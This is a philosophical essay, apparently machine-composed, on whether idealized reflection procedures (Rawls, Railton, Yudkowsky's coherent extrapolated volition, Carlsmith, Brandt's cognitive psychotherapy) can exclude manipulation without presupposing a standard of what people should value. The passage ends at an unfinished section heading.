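# Whether idealized reflection can exclude manipulation without assuming what people should value

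## Idealized reflection and the conditions placed on it

Idealized reflection is the thinking a person would do in better conditions than usual, with the relevant facts, plenty of time and a clear head. Many philosophers hold that what someone should value depends on what they would value after such reflection. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply this idea to very powerful AI systems. They suggest that if nobody can write down good values for such a system, its builders could perhaps have it work out what people would want on reflection, and serve that. Both groups usually want the reflection to be free of manipulation, coercion and distortion, since someone tricked or bullied into a view has hardly reflected on it. It is difficult to say what that freedom consists of.

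The same difficulty comes up in families. *Internal and External Reasons* (Williams 1981) discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family of soldiers urge him to join the army, though he hates everything about military life. Suppose that after a year of talk about honour over dinner, he changes his mind and enlists gladly. A friend thinks the family wore him down, while the family think he has finally understood what honour is. They may agree about every word spoken at those dinners, and Owen himself now sides with the family. His reflection was supposed to reveal what he should want, so we can't settle the matter by asking whether he ended up wanting something worth wanting, or even whether he reasoned well. It is unclear whether anyone can tell persuasion from manipulation here without first deciding what Owen should value.

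### Why theorists idealize

People often want things because they have made a mistake. In Williams's best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams found it "very odd" to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even though his false belief would explain why he drank it. Williams concluded that a desire gives a person no reason to act when it depends on a false belief. On this view, the man's reasons depend on what he would want if he knew what was in the bottle.

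The man in this case wants gin before and after reflection, and only his belief about the bottle needs correcting. Reflection can also change what a person wants. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but who would love it. Better acquaintance with pineapple produces a new desire. Williams went further, allowing that a person thinking alone, or "encouraged by the persuasions of others", may get a more concrete sense of what some outcome would be like, and may lose an old desire or gain a new one. He wanted this latitude because he thought it a mistake to treat a person's motives as fixed. But it also allows the Wingrave dinners to count as part of reflection. Once reflection can change a person's ends, and other people can take part in it, a theorist needs some way to distinguish persuasion that belongs in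 reflection from persuasion that does not.

### Five versions

Here, an *idealization procedure* is a specified way of improving a person's information and reflection. Its output is supposed to show or settle what that person should value. Theorists disagree about whose reflection to improve and what the improvement involves.

Roderick Firth's version, in his 1952 paper on the "ideal observer", concerns moral right and wrong rather than one person's good. On his analysis, calling an act right means roughly that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can picture all of them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Firth limits the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts because an observer who already knew which acts were right would merely report their rightness, which would make the definition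 circular.

John Rawls began with the moral judgments people already make. *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the conditions under which Rawls counted a judgment as "considered". The person making it should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls described such judgments as the ones most likely to display our moral capacities "without distortion". The person then looks for general principles that fit and explain these judgments, and when a principle and a judgment conflict, revises whichever seems weaker. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which the principles and judgments agree. The narrow form allows only small corrections to the starting judgments. In the wide form, which Rawls preferred, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments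 for them, and background theories in fields such as psychology and economics, and may end up with a very different sense of justice.

Some critics would also admit only starting judgments that have some justification. Knight reports that most proponents of the method reject this condition. They reply that reflection should work out, among other things, what counts as justification, so nobody should fix it in advance.

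Peter Railton's ideal advisor applies idealized reflection to a single person's good. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an actual person, A, full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. This idealized version, A+, also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's position. The question is about wants for A because A+ has different needs, such as having no use for more information when A may badly need some. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

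David Lewis gave the general pattern in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), which holds that the values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Among the questions he said this leaves open is what conditions are ideal. His answer was the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, which means picturing as thoroughly and vividly as one can what it would be like for the thing to come about. This condition concerns the quality of the picture, and both a good novelist and a good advertiser can supply a vivid one.

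The fifth version is Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that the first very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He starts from a case much like the petrol one. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but he actually hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan with horror.

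Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate each person alone in "a padded cell", so the procedure also has to model people growing up together and influencing one another. The AI would act where the resulting wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the job as superposing "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species", which plainly draws on Rawls.

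### What the non-manipulation condition does

Information, calm and consistency are not enough to exclude manipulation. A surgeon could give Lonnie every fact about his body and surroundings, along with a superb imagination, and in the same operation make him devoted to the surgeon. This idealized Lonnie would meet all of Railton's conditions, since he would know everything and choose efficient means to his ends. But he would want the original Lonnie to spend his life running the surgeon's errands. If the idealized Lonnie's advice determined what was good for the original Lonnie, a life spent running those errands would be good for him.

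Railton could answer that the surgeon added something the procedure did not call for. That seems right, but Railton grants in a footnote that even the knowledge and powers the procedure does call for may disturb the psychology they were meant to reveal. He compares this to the way asking people about their preferences can alter them. Yudkowsky gives the absurd example of a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Calling this a method for extrapolating Fred's volition would not make the result Fred's.

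Brainwashing is harder to detect than surgery. A man whose teachers have indoctrinated him since childhood may be calm, well informed and completely confident in his opinions, and have nothing to gain from them. Knight argues more generally that someone can satisfy Rawls's conditions and still reach a grossly mistaken judgment without doubting it at all.

Theorists therefore add, or quietly assume, a *non-manipulation condition*, which requires the reflection to be free of manipulation, coercion and distortion. Signs of it include Rawls's phrase "without distortion" and Yudkowsky's remark that the procedure may judge some "memetic dynamics" (ways ideas spread between people) "as not worth extrapolating". His example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

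The condition must also allow many influences. Teachers, novels and friends with good arguments all change what people care about, and reflection that excluded them all would have little to work with. A theorist also can't simply forbid large changes. Knight cites the philosopher Michael DePaul, who thinks that reflection may properly end in conversion, as when someone adopts the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche and gives up most of their earlier moral beliefs. A convert and a victim of indoctrination can look much alike from outside. The theorist wants *legitimate value change*, a change in someone's values that comes about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are. A *prior standard* is any norm needed before the procedure runs to determine which influences it excludes.

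### Process and content

On a *procedural account*, whether a person's values meet the standard depends on how the person came to hold them, not on what they are. Railton's account of a person's good is procedural, and he accepts that some people might be "put together" in such a way that rather unappetizing things are essential to their flourishing. He would rather call such ends morally bad, or ugly, than insist that they could never be part of anyone's good.

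On a *substantive account*, the conditions on reflection depend at least partly on the content of what the person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists rival proposals for the circumstances in which a person's desires would reveal reasons to act. Full information, Williams's faultless deliberation from the motives a person already has, and Richard Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" are near the procedural end. John McDowell's proposal that the person be ideally virtuous is at the substantive end, because checking whether someone meets this condition requires some view of what virtue is, and so of what a good person cares about.

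For Michael Smith (2009), to judge something desirable is to believe that one would want it in a state that escapes all criticism "from the point of view of reason". This account is difficult to classify because it depends on what counts as such criticism. It is procedural if people can be criticized only for confusion and contradiction, but if they can also be criticized for having cruelty as an aim, the account includes an assumption about what people should value.

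Procedural accounts are appealing because they are meant to correct people without telling them what to value. The man who mistakes petrol for gin learns what is in his glass, but nobody tells him whether he should want gin.

### Making value and finding it

A separate disagreement concerns how the output of reflection relates to value. On the *constitutive reading*, the output makes something valuable for a person. Sobel defines subjective theories of well-being as those on which the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what is good for someone. On the *evidential reading*, the output is only evidence of what is valuable, and it might be wrong.

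The philosopher David Enoch, whom Sobel quotes and answers, points out that it makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the reading wrong, and we would no longer have that reason to charge it.

A prior standard threatens the constitutive reading most. Someone who treats reflection as evidence of what a person should value can use outside knowledge to test it. If they already know that cruelty is bad, they can distrust any reflection that endorses cruelty and still hope to learn from reflection about less obvious matters. On the constitutive reading, however, there are no facts about what the person should value until the procedure has run. If the non-manipulation condition relies on such facts, something other than the reflection has supplied them. A standard that concerned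 only good reasoning might do less harm, depending on what it included.

Some theories don't fit neatly on either side. Railton holds that facts about A's constitution and circumstances, rather than the wants of A+, make a thing good for A. Those facts also explain why A+ would give the advice he does. Lonnie, for example, needs clear fluids because of the state of his body. Railton can therefore say that the surgeon's Lonnie-Plus is an unreliable guide to Lonnie's good, although Railton still identifies the relevant facts as the ones A+ would rely on. Reflective equilibrium is compatible with either reading. A person can use it to look for moral truths that hold independently of it, or can think that moral truth is just whatever survives it. The builders of an AI system could likewise adopt Yudkowsky's proposal because they think extrapolated wishes define the good, or because they have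 no better guide to it.

### Four things a baseline could be

When we call an influence distorting, we compare the person under it with a baseline. The word "baseline" can cover very different things, and Owen Wingrave's change of heart looks different depending on which one we use.

It could be a *value baseline*, a prior standard for which values a person should have. Suppose the friend thinks family pride is a poor reason to risk one's life. Then whatever moved Owen towards the army is suspect because it led him there, and the friend might have considered the same year of dinners good parenting if it had led him to medicine.

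A *reasoning standard* specifies what counts as reasoning well without naming the values to be reached. It could require Owen to check what his family told him about army life, avoid contradicting himself, and not ignore objections he cannot answer. He might meet all these requirements and enlist, or fail them and stay at home. But philosophers disagree about what the standard should contain. Williams doubted that sound deliberation could give Owen a new motive to enlist when all his existing motives were against it. A philosopher who thinks that reason alone can recommend ends will disagree, and will judge the same dinners by a different standard.

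The third candidate is the person's own present attitudes. Before the dinners began, Owen may have had views about how he wanted to make up his mind, for instance that guilt should play no part. Yudkowsky relies on an attitude of this kind when he discusses Fred's hatred, which Fred himself wishes to be rid of. Yudkowsky also applies the idea to the procedure itself, in the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". This approach requires no outside value. But Owen's attitudes may conflict, and his family had been shaping them long before the first dinner.

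Last, the baseline could be a *default course*, the way a person's values would have developed without a given influence. If the family had kept quiet, Owen would presumably have gone on hating the army. This descriptive comparison shows that the dinners made a difference, but not whether the difference was for the worse, since a good teacher also changes how pupils would otherwise have developed. Someone also has to choose which influences to remove. Owen is still the son of soldiers without the dinners, and if his upbringing is removed as well, it is hard to say whose values would have been developing.

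## The argument that the conditions need a prior standard

Owen Wingrave's friend and his family could each write rules for a fair discussion at the dinner table. Both would probably draw on what they already thought about soldiering or good reasoning. Some philosophers suspect that every non-manipulation condition depends on earlier views like these. This suspicion can be stated as an argument in five steps.

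1. An idealization procedure must exclude some of the influences that change people's values. Otherwise it can output anything.
2. Nobody can pick out those influences in purely descriptive terms without misclassifying clear cases.
3. So the exclusion relies on a norm about values or about reasoning.
4. That norm cannot come from the same procedure, which would be circular, or from a further procedure, which would start a regress.
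5. So someone must fix the norm in advance, and the procedure does not supply the standard that people wanted from it.

A purely descriptive term states what happened without evaluating it. "Read" is purely descriptive in "She read the book in a week," but "fooled" in "the book fooled her" also implies a judgment about what happened.

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein stated the argument briefly. Many idealizations are possible, he wrote, and nobody can choose among them without looking at their results, which takes "an independent standard of practical reason". Sobel quotes this argument in order to reject it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) works through the cases that make it tempting. He objects to the constitutive reading, though he had long treated it as his best guess.

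### Why the procedure must exclude something

The surgeon's operation on Lonnie-Plus is one of many ways to produce arbitrary values. Carlsmith points out that enough blows to the head, brainwashing or rewiring could make anyone want to eat bricks more than anything else.

One remedy is to let the procedure add knowledge but forbid it to change any values, which requires being able to identify those values beforehand. That would be possible for Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a particular slot in its design. They could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, check the slot after each upgrade, and undo any upgrade that altered it. But they wouldn't need idealization to find out what Clippy values, because they could read the slot. People have no such slot. Their beliefs, habits and desires are mixed together and often conflict, and the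 procedure is meant to turn them into something definite. On the constitutive reading, the values that matter are whatever the procedure produces, so a theorist can't hold them fixed while it runs.

### The novel, the machine and the galaxy

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too, and the question is whether her idealized self should read it. Reading it could be seen as brainwashing or as discovering a more compelling vision of life, which is how she would see it herself after finishing the book.

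Suppose a complete record shows that the altruist buys the book, reads it over a week, sleeps well, discusses it with her sister and stops giving to charity. People who think she has gained an insight and people who think the book has manipulated her can both accept all of this. They disagree about whether the book's considerations deserve the weight she now gives them. More detail might not settle this. If it turned out that the book worked by flattering her, an admirer of the book could reply that a lifelong altruist is bound to feel flattered on learning that her own life matters.

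The same thing can happen without any argument, as in Carlsmith's example of machines that induce bliss. Regular users come to regard time in the machine as the highest good because it produces such strong reward signals in their brains. These signals are the same in kind as those that accompany travel, fine food or romantic love. Someone who now cares more about things other than pleasure would change her mind after using one. We could call this an addiction that she endorses, or a discovery of how good the experience is. Lewis's condition of full imaginative acquaintance seems to favour using the machine, since a person who has never used it can hardly picture the experience accurately. Setting a limit on the strength of the signal would require some view about how much pleasure should count, since falling in love is also overwhelming.

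Honest advice does not remove the difficulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats rational persuasion as generally unproblematic, but identifies persuading someone to make a "transformative" choice as one edge case. A person can learn certain things only by making such a choice, and making it will change what they value. Entering the machine is such a choice. Even if a friend with good evidence truthfully told the altruist that she would be glad she went in, we still would not know whether she should be glad.

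Carlsmith also describes a case with no author or machine-builder to blame. No human brain could hold full information, so he imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe his ideal world, which consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is "kind of like happiness" and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which galaxy Joe considers a mistake of "truly ridiculous severity".

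By hypothesis, Joe would agree with Galaxy Joe if he gained the same knowledge and capacity to use it. Galaxy Joe may have noticed something precious that Joe cannot see, or he may at some point have stopped being any guide to what matters for Joe. Both explanations are equally consistent with the history, because every step added knowledge and the capacity to use it.

These cases support the argument less than they seem to, because premise 2 is about clear cases and people could reasonably disagree about all three. They may show only that "manipulation" is a vague word. As Carlsmith observes, there are bald people even though it is indeterminate exactly who counts as bald. To refute a descriptive test, a critic needs a case that nearly everyone would say the test misclassifies.

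### Could it have persuaded anyone of anything?

Carlsmith discusses one such test, which came out of conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman. If an influence would have worked whatever its content, that counts against its legitimacy. If Bob, a fiery orator, can convince a listener of anything, then his convincing her of a particular claim doesn't count in the claim's favor. The same is true of a pattern of pixels that could convince her of anything. This test is attractive because it is descriptive. An experimenter could in principle change the message, keep everything else the same, and see whether the listener was still convinced. The test also gives the right answer about the surgeon who made Lonnie-Plus devoted to him, since the same operation could have made Lonnie-Plus devoted to anybody.

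But the test counts against attachments that hardly anyone would call manipulated. People who love their home town would mostly have loved another town if they had grown up there, and much the same goes for families. A defender could answer that these attachments should be suspect on reflection too. Some moral philosophers think an ideally reflective person would be impartial between her own town and everyone else's. But that is a view about what people should value, and the test was supposed to work without one. The defender could also say that content-independence is only one mark against an influence and that other considerations can outweigh it, but we would then need to know what those considerations are.

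The test also misses harmful ideas that work through their content. The egoist novel might convert readers because of what it says about egoism, while a novel in the same style about thrift might not persuade them. Carlsmith worries that there may be much worse ideas of this kind, which could take over the mind of anyone careless enough to seek full information. The test would not exclude these ideas, because a different message in their place would not have the same effect.

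We usually distrust an influence that could have convinced us of anything because it is a poor guide to the truth. That reason is available only on the evidential reading, which is a further problem for the constitutive reading.

Premise 2 requires that every descriptive test fail, and the failure of one test does not show this. Still, non-manipulation conditions written for practical use tend to rely on evaluative terms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out values for an AI model and allows influence only through "legitimate means" such as evidence and "well-reasoned argument", not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Someone applying this rule to the novel would first have to decide whether the reader's response to it was a weakness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation partly by its damage to a person's reasoning and rational decision-making.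 This is a standard for reasoning, and applying it requires an account of how undamaged reasoning would have gone.

### What full information leaves open

Full information looks like the most neutral condition, and Carlsmith finds it the most compelling. It corrects mistakes like the one about the petrol. The more general thought behind it is that if there are no independent truths about value, a person who has every fact is not missing anything, and what to value is up to them.

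The full-information condition is less neutral than it looks. Some people have little interest in the truth, and a few would choose comfortable self-deception if they could. A theorist who gives their idealized selves every fact overrides that preference. Full experience of the world would also include reading the egoist novel. Withholding the book as brainwashing would leave the altruist's information incomplete, but providing it would settle the dispute in the book's favour.

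Even a person who will eventually learn everything has to learn it in some order. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who meets Suzy, a fan of the Stoics and of cryptocurrency, follows her to Delaware for her medical residency, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Ideal reflection might also depend on the order of events. An altruist who reads the egoist novel before she ever nurses a sick friend might end up with different values from one who nurses the friend first.

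Sometimes one experience makes another impossible. In Sobel's example, an advisor has to compare all of a person's possible first kisses, but can have only one of them as somebody who has never kissed anyone. In a 1994 paper, Sobel considered whether forgetting would help. As crazy88 and a co-author explain on the discussion site LessWrong, the advisor would live one possible life, forget it, live the next with a fresh mind, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive the advisor mad. A theorist could stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but perhaps anyone who still resembled the original person would go mad. The stipulation also adds another condition, and "sane" is hardly a descriptive word.

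*Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's 1994 argument and replies that the argument requires an advisor who never errs. If the advisor can make mistakes, gaps in its experience and occasional contradictions matter less. This is a good reply on the evidential reading, but on the constitutive reading it is hard to see what would make the advice mistaken.

The philosopher Connie Rosati thinks the idea of a fully informed advisor may be incoherent. In her example, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her work, the choice is between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such an advisor to be impossible,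 and suggests that Rosati might accept a more modest account, in which the person knows everything that *she* is capable of knowing. This would keep the advisor recognizable, but it would not settle which capacities the person should develop.

Facts also don't resolve conflicts among a person's own opinions. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it permissible to buy the suit when the money could have saved a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. He has to give up one of these opinions, but he could learn the exact cost of saving a child and still not know which. Carlsmith supposes that he would give up the view that the cases are morally alike, but somebody else with the same facts might instead stop thinking it permissible to buy the suit.

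The underlying problem is the gap between fact and value. Many people who favour idealization agree with David Hume that facts about the world do not by themselves determine what anyone should want for its own sake. Carlsmith argues that they should therefore never have expected full information to do so, because perfect knowledge is still knowledge of facts. Full information also doesn't guarantee that a person's preferences will be stable. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* finds nothing incoherent in a fully informed person whose intrinsic preferences change. If the altruist wavers between altruism and egoism while knowing every fact, we can't choose between her two states by asking which was better informed.

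### The circle and the regress

If excluding manipulation requires a norm, someone who trusts reflection will want to use reflection to choose that norm. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses the view that AI systems should help people reach conclusions they would authentically endorse, ideally in reflective equilibrium. But the endorsement counts for little if someone has manipulated the reflection that led to it. We would have to know what manipulation is before we could use the equilibrium to identify it. The philosopher Crispin Wright avoids this kind of circularity by requiring that we can specify ideal conditions without relying on the facts they are supposed to settle.

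*Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalizes the endorsement test for AI systems whose users' preferences change over time. Its measure, D_refl(τ; θ_T), is how dissatisfied a person would be if they looked back on the whole course of events, τ, with their final preferences, θ_T. Dissatisfaction is high when they would prefer some readily available alternative, and the designer sets how much is acceptable, ε_refl. The test would detect a purchase that the buyer comes to regret, but the converted egoist and the contented user of the bliss machine have no regrets, so both would score close to zero. On its own, the test has the weakness that leads Carlsmith to call self-ratification "too cheap", though the paper uses it alongside other constraints that might detect the cases it misses.

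Using a further procedure to answer the question only postpones it. Suppose a panel of the altruist's possible selves decides which books her idealized self may read. Somebody first has to decide which books the panel may read, because selves who have read the egoist novel will recommend it, and selves who have not may want to ban it. A regress of panels would be harmless if every panel reached the same verdict, but here the verdict depends on who is on the panel.

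Premise 4 omits the possibility that the norm could come from the attitudes the altruist has before any procedure begins. Carlsmith doubts that people's actual attitudes are settled enough to supply the norm, but using them involves neither a circle nor a regress. The norm would be fixed in advance, as premise 5 requires, and by the altruist herself.

### From a norm to a value baseline

If the argument succeeds, it shows that the non-manipulation condition needs a prior standard. It does not show that the condition needs a value baseline, because Premise 3 refers to a norm about values *or* reasoning.

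A rule against false statements, for example, constrains a novelist without mentioning altruism. People also have views about how their own values should form, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls "preference-change preferences". It describes a view that manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are fine. An altruist who thinks novels are a good way to change her mind could use such preferences to admit the egoist novel, and one who trusts only explicit argument could use them to refuse it, without either needing a theory of what is worth wanting.

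The slide is harder to avoid for anyone determined to exclude the novel. A thin standard of reasoning, which requires only true premises and valid inferences, doesn't exclude it. A critic can add the requirement that readers give other people's interests their proper weight. But a rule about how much weight those interests deserve is a view about what to value, even if we call it a rule of reasoning.

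The theorist could instead keep the thin standard and accept the result. The altruist's conversion would then be a legitimate value change, and her dismay beforehand would only be the feeling of expecting to lose something she cares about. Nothing in the five steps shows that this is wrong, though many people will find it hard to accept. Someone who rejects it because they think egoism is a bad way to live is assuming a value baseline of their own.

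### Standards that do no harm

Premise 5 also assumes that any prior standard spoils the procedure. Sobel's reply to Ripstein gives a good reason to doubt this. He describes a test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. They can also run the test double-blind. The testers rely on a norm fixed in advance, that she should get an accurate impression of each flavour, but this norm does not favour any of the flavours.

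Sobel thinks idealized reflection can rest on the same norm. A desire formed on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is. So anyone who thinks desires determine a person's good has a reason to insist on accuracy, without first deciding which desires are good.

The ice cream test works partly because it doesn't change the taster. Norlin notes that eating licorice ice cream does not give a person different tastes, whereas choosing between sympathy and obtuseness means cultivating or suppressing certain sensibilities. The bliss machine is more like the second choice. Its user may get a perfectly accurate impression of what it is like, but by then the machine has also changed the values she judges it by. Requiring accuracy is still harmless here, but we can no longer use it to decide whether to trust her verdict.

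The harm done by a less neutral standard depends on whether the reading is constitutive or evidential. crazy88 and co-author read Yudkowsky's proposal, applied to one person, as evidential. A designer who agrees with them could follow *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that methods of eliciting preferences inevitably embed assumptions about what is worth caring about, such as individual consumption or collective goods, and that we should acknowledge these assumptions openly. The designer can state them, let people dispute them, and carry on. A philosopher who hoped that reflection would explain why anything is worth caring about can't do the same, because the assumptions would need explaining too.

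## Brandt's attempt at value-free reflection

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", a method meant to criticize people's desires without assuming anything about what is worth wanting. Rawls's critics had complained that he built liberal democratic values into the "original position", the imaginary situation in which people choose principles of justice. Piper writes in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that Brandt was trying to avoid the same complaint. He thought that justification in ethics should rest on facts and logic alone. He suggested that "rationally desired", which he defined without using value words, could replace "good".

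Brandt also listed the influences that the reflection must exclude. If a non-manipulation condition can be stated without assuming what people should value, his list is a good place to look for one.

### The procedure

In cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, "in an ideally vivid way" and at an appropriate time. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes Brandt's restrictions on this process. It may use only reflection on available information, not anyone's prestige, evaluative language, "extrinsic reward or punishment", or artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. A desire is rational if the process would produce it or if it would survive the process, and irrational if it could not survive.

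*Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, explains two of these terms. Available information is whatever the person could in theory learn from the science of their time. It is ideally vivid when the person takes it in while alert, in plenty of detail and without doubting it.

Despite its name, the procedure needs no therapist. Brandt looked at existing therapies and kept only the parts in which patients face facts and logic. He used theories of conditioning to explain why these parts might work. If someone repeatedly experiences a neutral thing together with a pleasant one, they come to want the neutral thing too. The liking then spreads to similar things, which psychologists call stimulus generalization. People can also unlearn desires, and Piper sets out the three ways Brandt describes. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant takes the place of the pleasant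 thing. In inhibition, the pairing stops and the desire gradually fades. In discrimination, which matters most for Brandt's argument, people remind themselves how the thing they like differs from similar things.

### A craving for condensed milk

Piper gives the example of an adult who craves condensed milk because of an association formed in infancy. Suppose his mother gave it to him while she held him, and he came to connect it with comfort. He now eats it by the tin and neglects his friends.

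He first needs to check that he wants the milk for its own sake. Brandt's test is whether he would still want it if he put aside all thoughts about its probable consequences. If he wanted the milk only to strengthen his bones, he would need no special procedure, because he could find out whether it does so.

Next he collects the relevant facts, which might include how the craving began, that the milk no longer comes with affection, that his friends would offer him affection, and what so much sugar does to his teeth. He goes over these facts repeatedly and in detail. Brandt says only that he should do this at an appropriate time, which would presumably include the moment he reaches for the tin opener. Meanwhile, no admired doctor tells him to stop, nobody calls him greedy or pays him to abstain, and no hypnotist relaxes him.

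Brandt's theory predicts that thinking about the difference between milk and affection will weaken the link between them. His craving for condensed milk is irrational if it fades as he does this, and rational if it would remain however often he went over the facts. The test doesn't require anyone to tell him that condensed milk is a poor thing to live for.

### Why each influence is on the list

Sennett explains that Brandt excluded the four influences because each could bring somebody's values into the process. But excluding them also requires a view about how people should make up their minds.

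The man might give up condensed milk because a doctor he admires disapproves of it, without considering any of the facts. Excluding the doctor's prestige seems sensible if people should respond to what they hear and not to who says it, but not everyone accepts that they should. A music student may trust her teacher's taste for years before she can hear what the teacher hears, and some religious believers think that deferring to a holy person is the right way to learn how to live. Brandt also can't exclude deference altogether. The man believes what he reads about sugar in medical journals largely because of the journals' standing, so Brandt has to let prestige affect beliefs but stop it from affecting desires.

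The ban on evaluative language depends on a more controversial view, that such language adds pressure to the facts rather than stating them. If a friend called the man selfish, he might stop out of shame, and Brandt would attribute this to pressure. But some philosophers think that selfishness is itself a fact about how he behaves, so the ban withholds relevant information. The ban therefore favors some theories of what values are over others, even though it doesn't favor valuing particular things, such as milk or friendship.

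Reward and punishment are easier to exclude, since enough money or electric shocks could change almost any desire. However, Brandt's psychology explains learned desires by pairings with pleasant and unpleasant things, so he can hardly object to such pairings in general. If the man pictures a dentist's drill whenever he opens a tin, he is pairing the milk with something unpleasant, as an experimenter with a shock machine would. The difference, which the word "extrinsic" marks, is that sugar really does lead to the drill, whereas the experimenter has added the shock. The ban therefore depends on the norm behind Sobel's ice cream test, that a desire should respond to what its object is really like.

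Brandt's ban on relaxation is the most puzzling, because Rawls wanted people to be calm when they made moral judgments. Sennett points out that some therapies combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, apparently because a relaxed patient takes in information more easily. Someone terrified of spiders may be unable to think about them until she has calmed down. Brandt's best reason for the ban may be that a pleasant feeling could make her like whatever she was thinking about, as a reward would. But he would still have to explain why a sedative counts as artificial but not a hot bath.

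Sennett also asks why Brandt kept repetition, vividness and good timing, since a person can appreciate a fact without them. He concedes that they look more innocent than the influences Brandt banned, because they don't seem to depend on anybody's earlier values. But the therapies Brandt drew on often combined facts with other methods, so their success is weak evidence that facts alone would change desires.

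### Distortion without a manipulator

Manipulation and coercion usually involve another person. *Distortion* is broader and covers anything that makes a person's reflection misrepresent what they are reflecting on, whether or not anybody intended it. Brandt was mostly concerned with distortion. In a later essay, which Fehige and Wessels summarize in their collection *Preferences* (1998), he lists seven defects that reflection on facts can expose in a preference. One is that the preference came from "suggestions by teachers". The rest can easily arise without another person's influence. For example, a preference may depend on a temporary state, as when a hungry shopper buys too much food, or the person may have overlooked something unpleasant about what they want.

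A standard of good reasoning is enough to identify some distortions. If a man dislikes all dogs because one bit him, he has generalized from an unusual case. We can point this out without taking a view on whether dogs are worth liking.

This is harder to say about another of Brandt's cases, which Piper describes, in which severe childhood deprivation produces a lasting desire. A woman who grew up poor may spend her life accumulating money. Perhaps her childhood led her to exaggerate its importance, or perhaps it taught her something about money that richer people never learn. We can't tell which without a value baseline, in this case some idea of how much money matters.

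Brandt doesn't need to decide, because he can ask the woman to reflect on where her desire came from and see whether it fades. Piper doubts that it would, since she might feel proud of how far she has come. If the desire didn't fade, Brandt would call it rational. He avoids a value baseline by asking only whether the desire survives reflection, but its survival doesn't tell us whether her childhood distorted her view of money.

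### Choosing how to present the facts

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), the philosopher David Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on their desires. A smoker could think of her risk of lung cancer as the percentage of smokers who get it, the percentage who don't, or a crowd of faces with some crossed out. All three can be accurate and vivid. Someone who chooses the crowd because it is the most likely to make her stop smoking has already decided that she should stop. They could instead choose the version that best helps her understand the risk. That would be a reasoning standard, but they would need to explain what understanding a risk involves.

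A manipulator could use this freedom of choice. A tobacco company could follow all four of Brandt's bans by using no celebrities, praise, free gifts or sedatives. It would also have to mention that smoking causes cancer, since Brandt requires all the relevant information. But it could still present this fact in the least disturbing way, at a moment when the smoker was unlikely to worry.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard objects that vivid attention to some facts can disable good judgment. Suppose a paramedic repeatedly pictures what families feel when his patients die. Everything he pictures is true, but he may lose the desire to go on working. Brandt could reply that the paramedic should also picture the people he has saved, but the deaths might still affect him more. Brandt would then have to call the paramedic's original desire to do the job irrational. Most people would say instead that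 the pictures had overwhelmed him, but that relies on a view of good judgment that Brandt's procedure doesn't supply. Velleman's objection is compatible with there being some ideal way to present the facts, but if Gibbard is right, even a perfectly vivid presentation could mislead.

### Desires that are hard to shift

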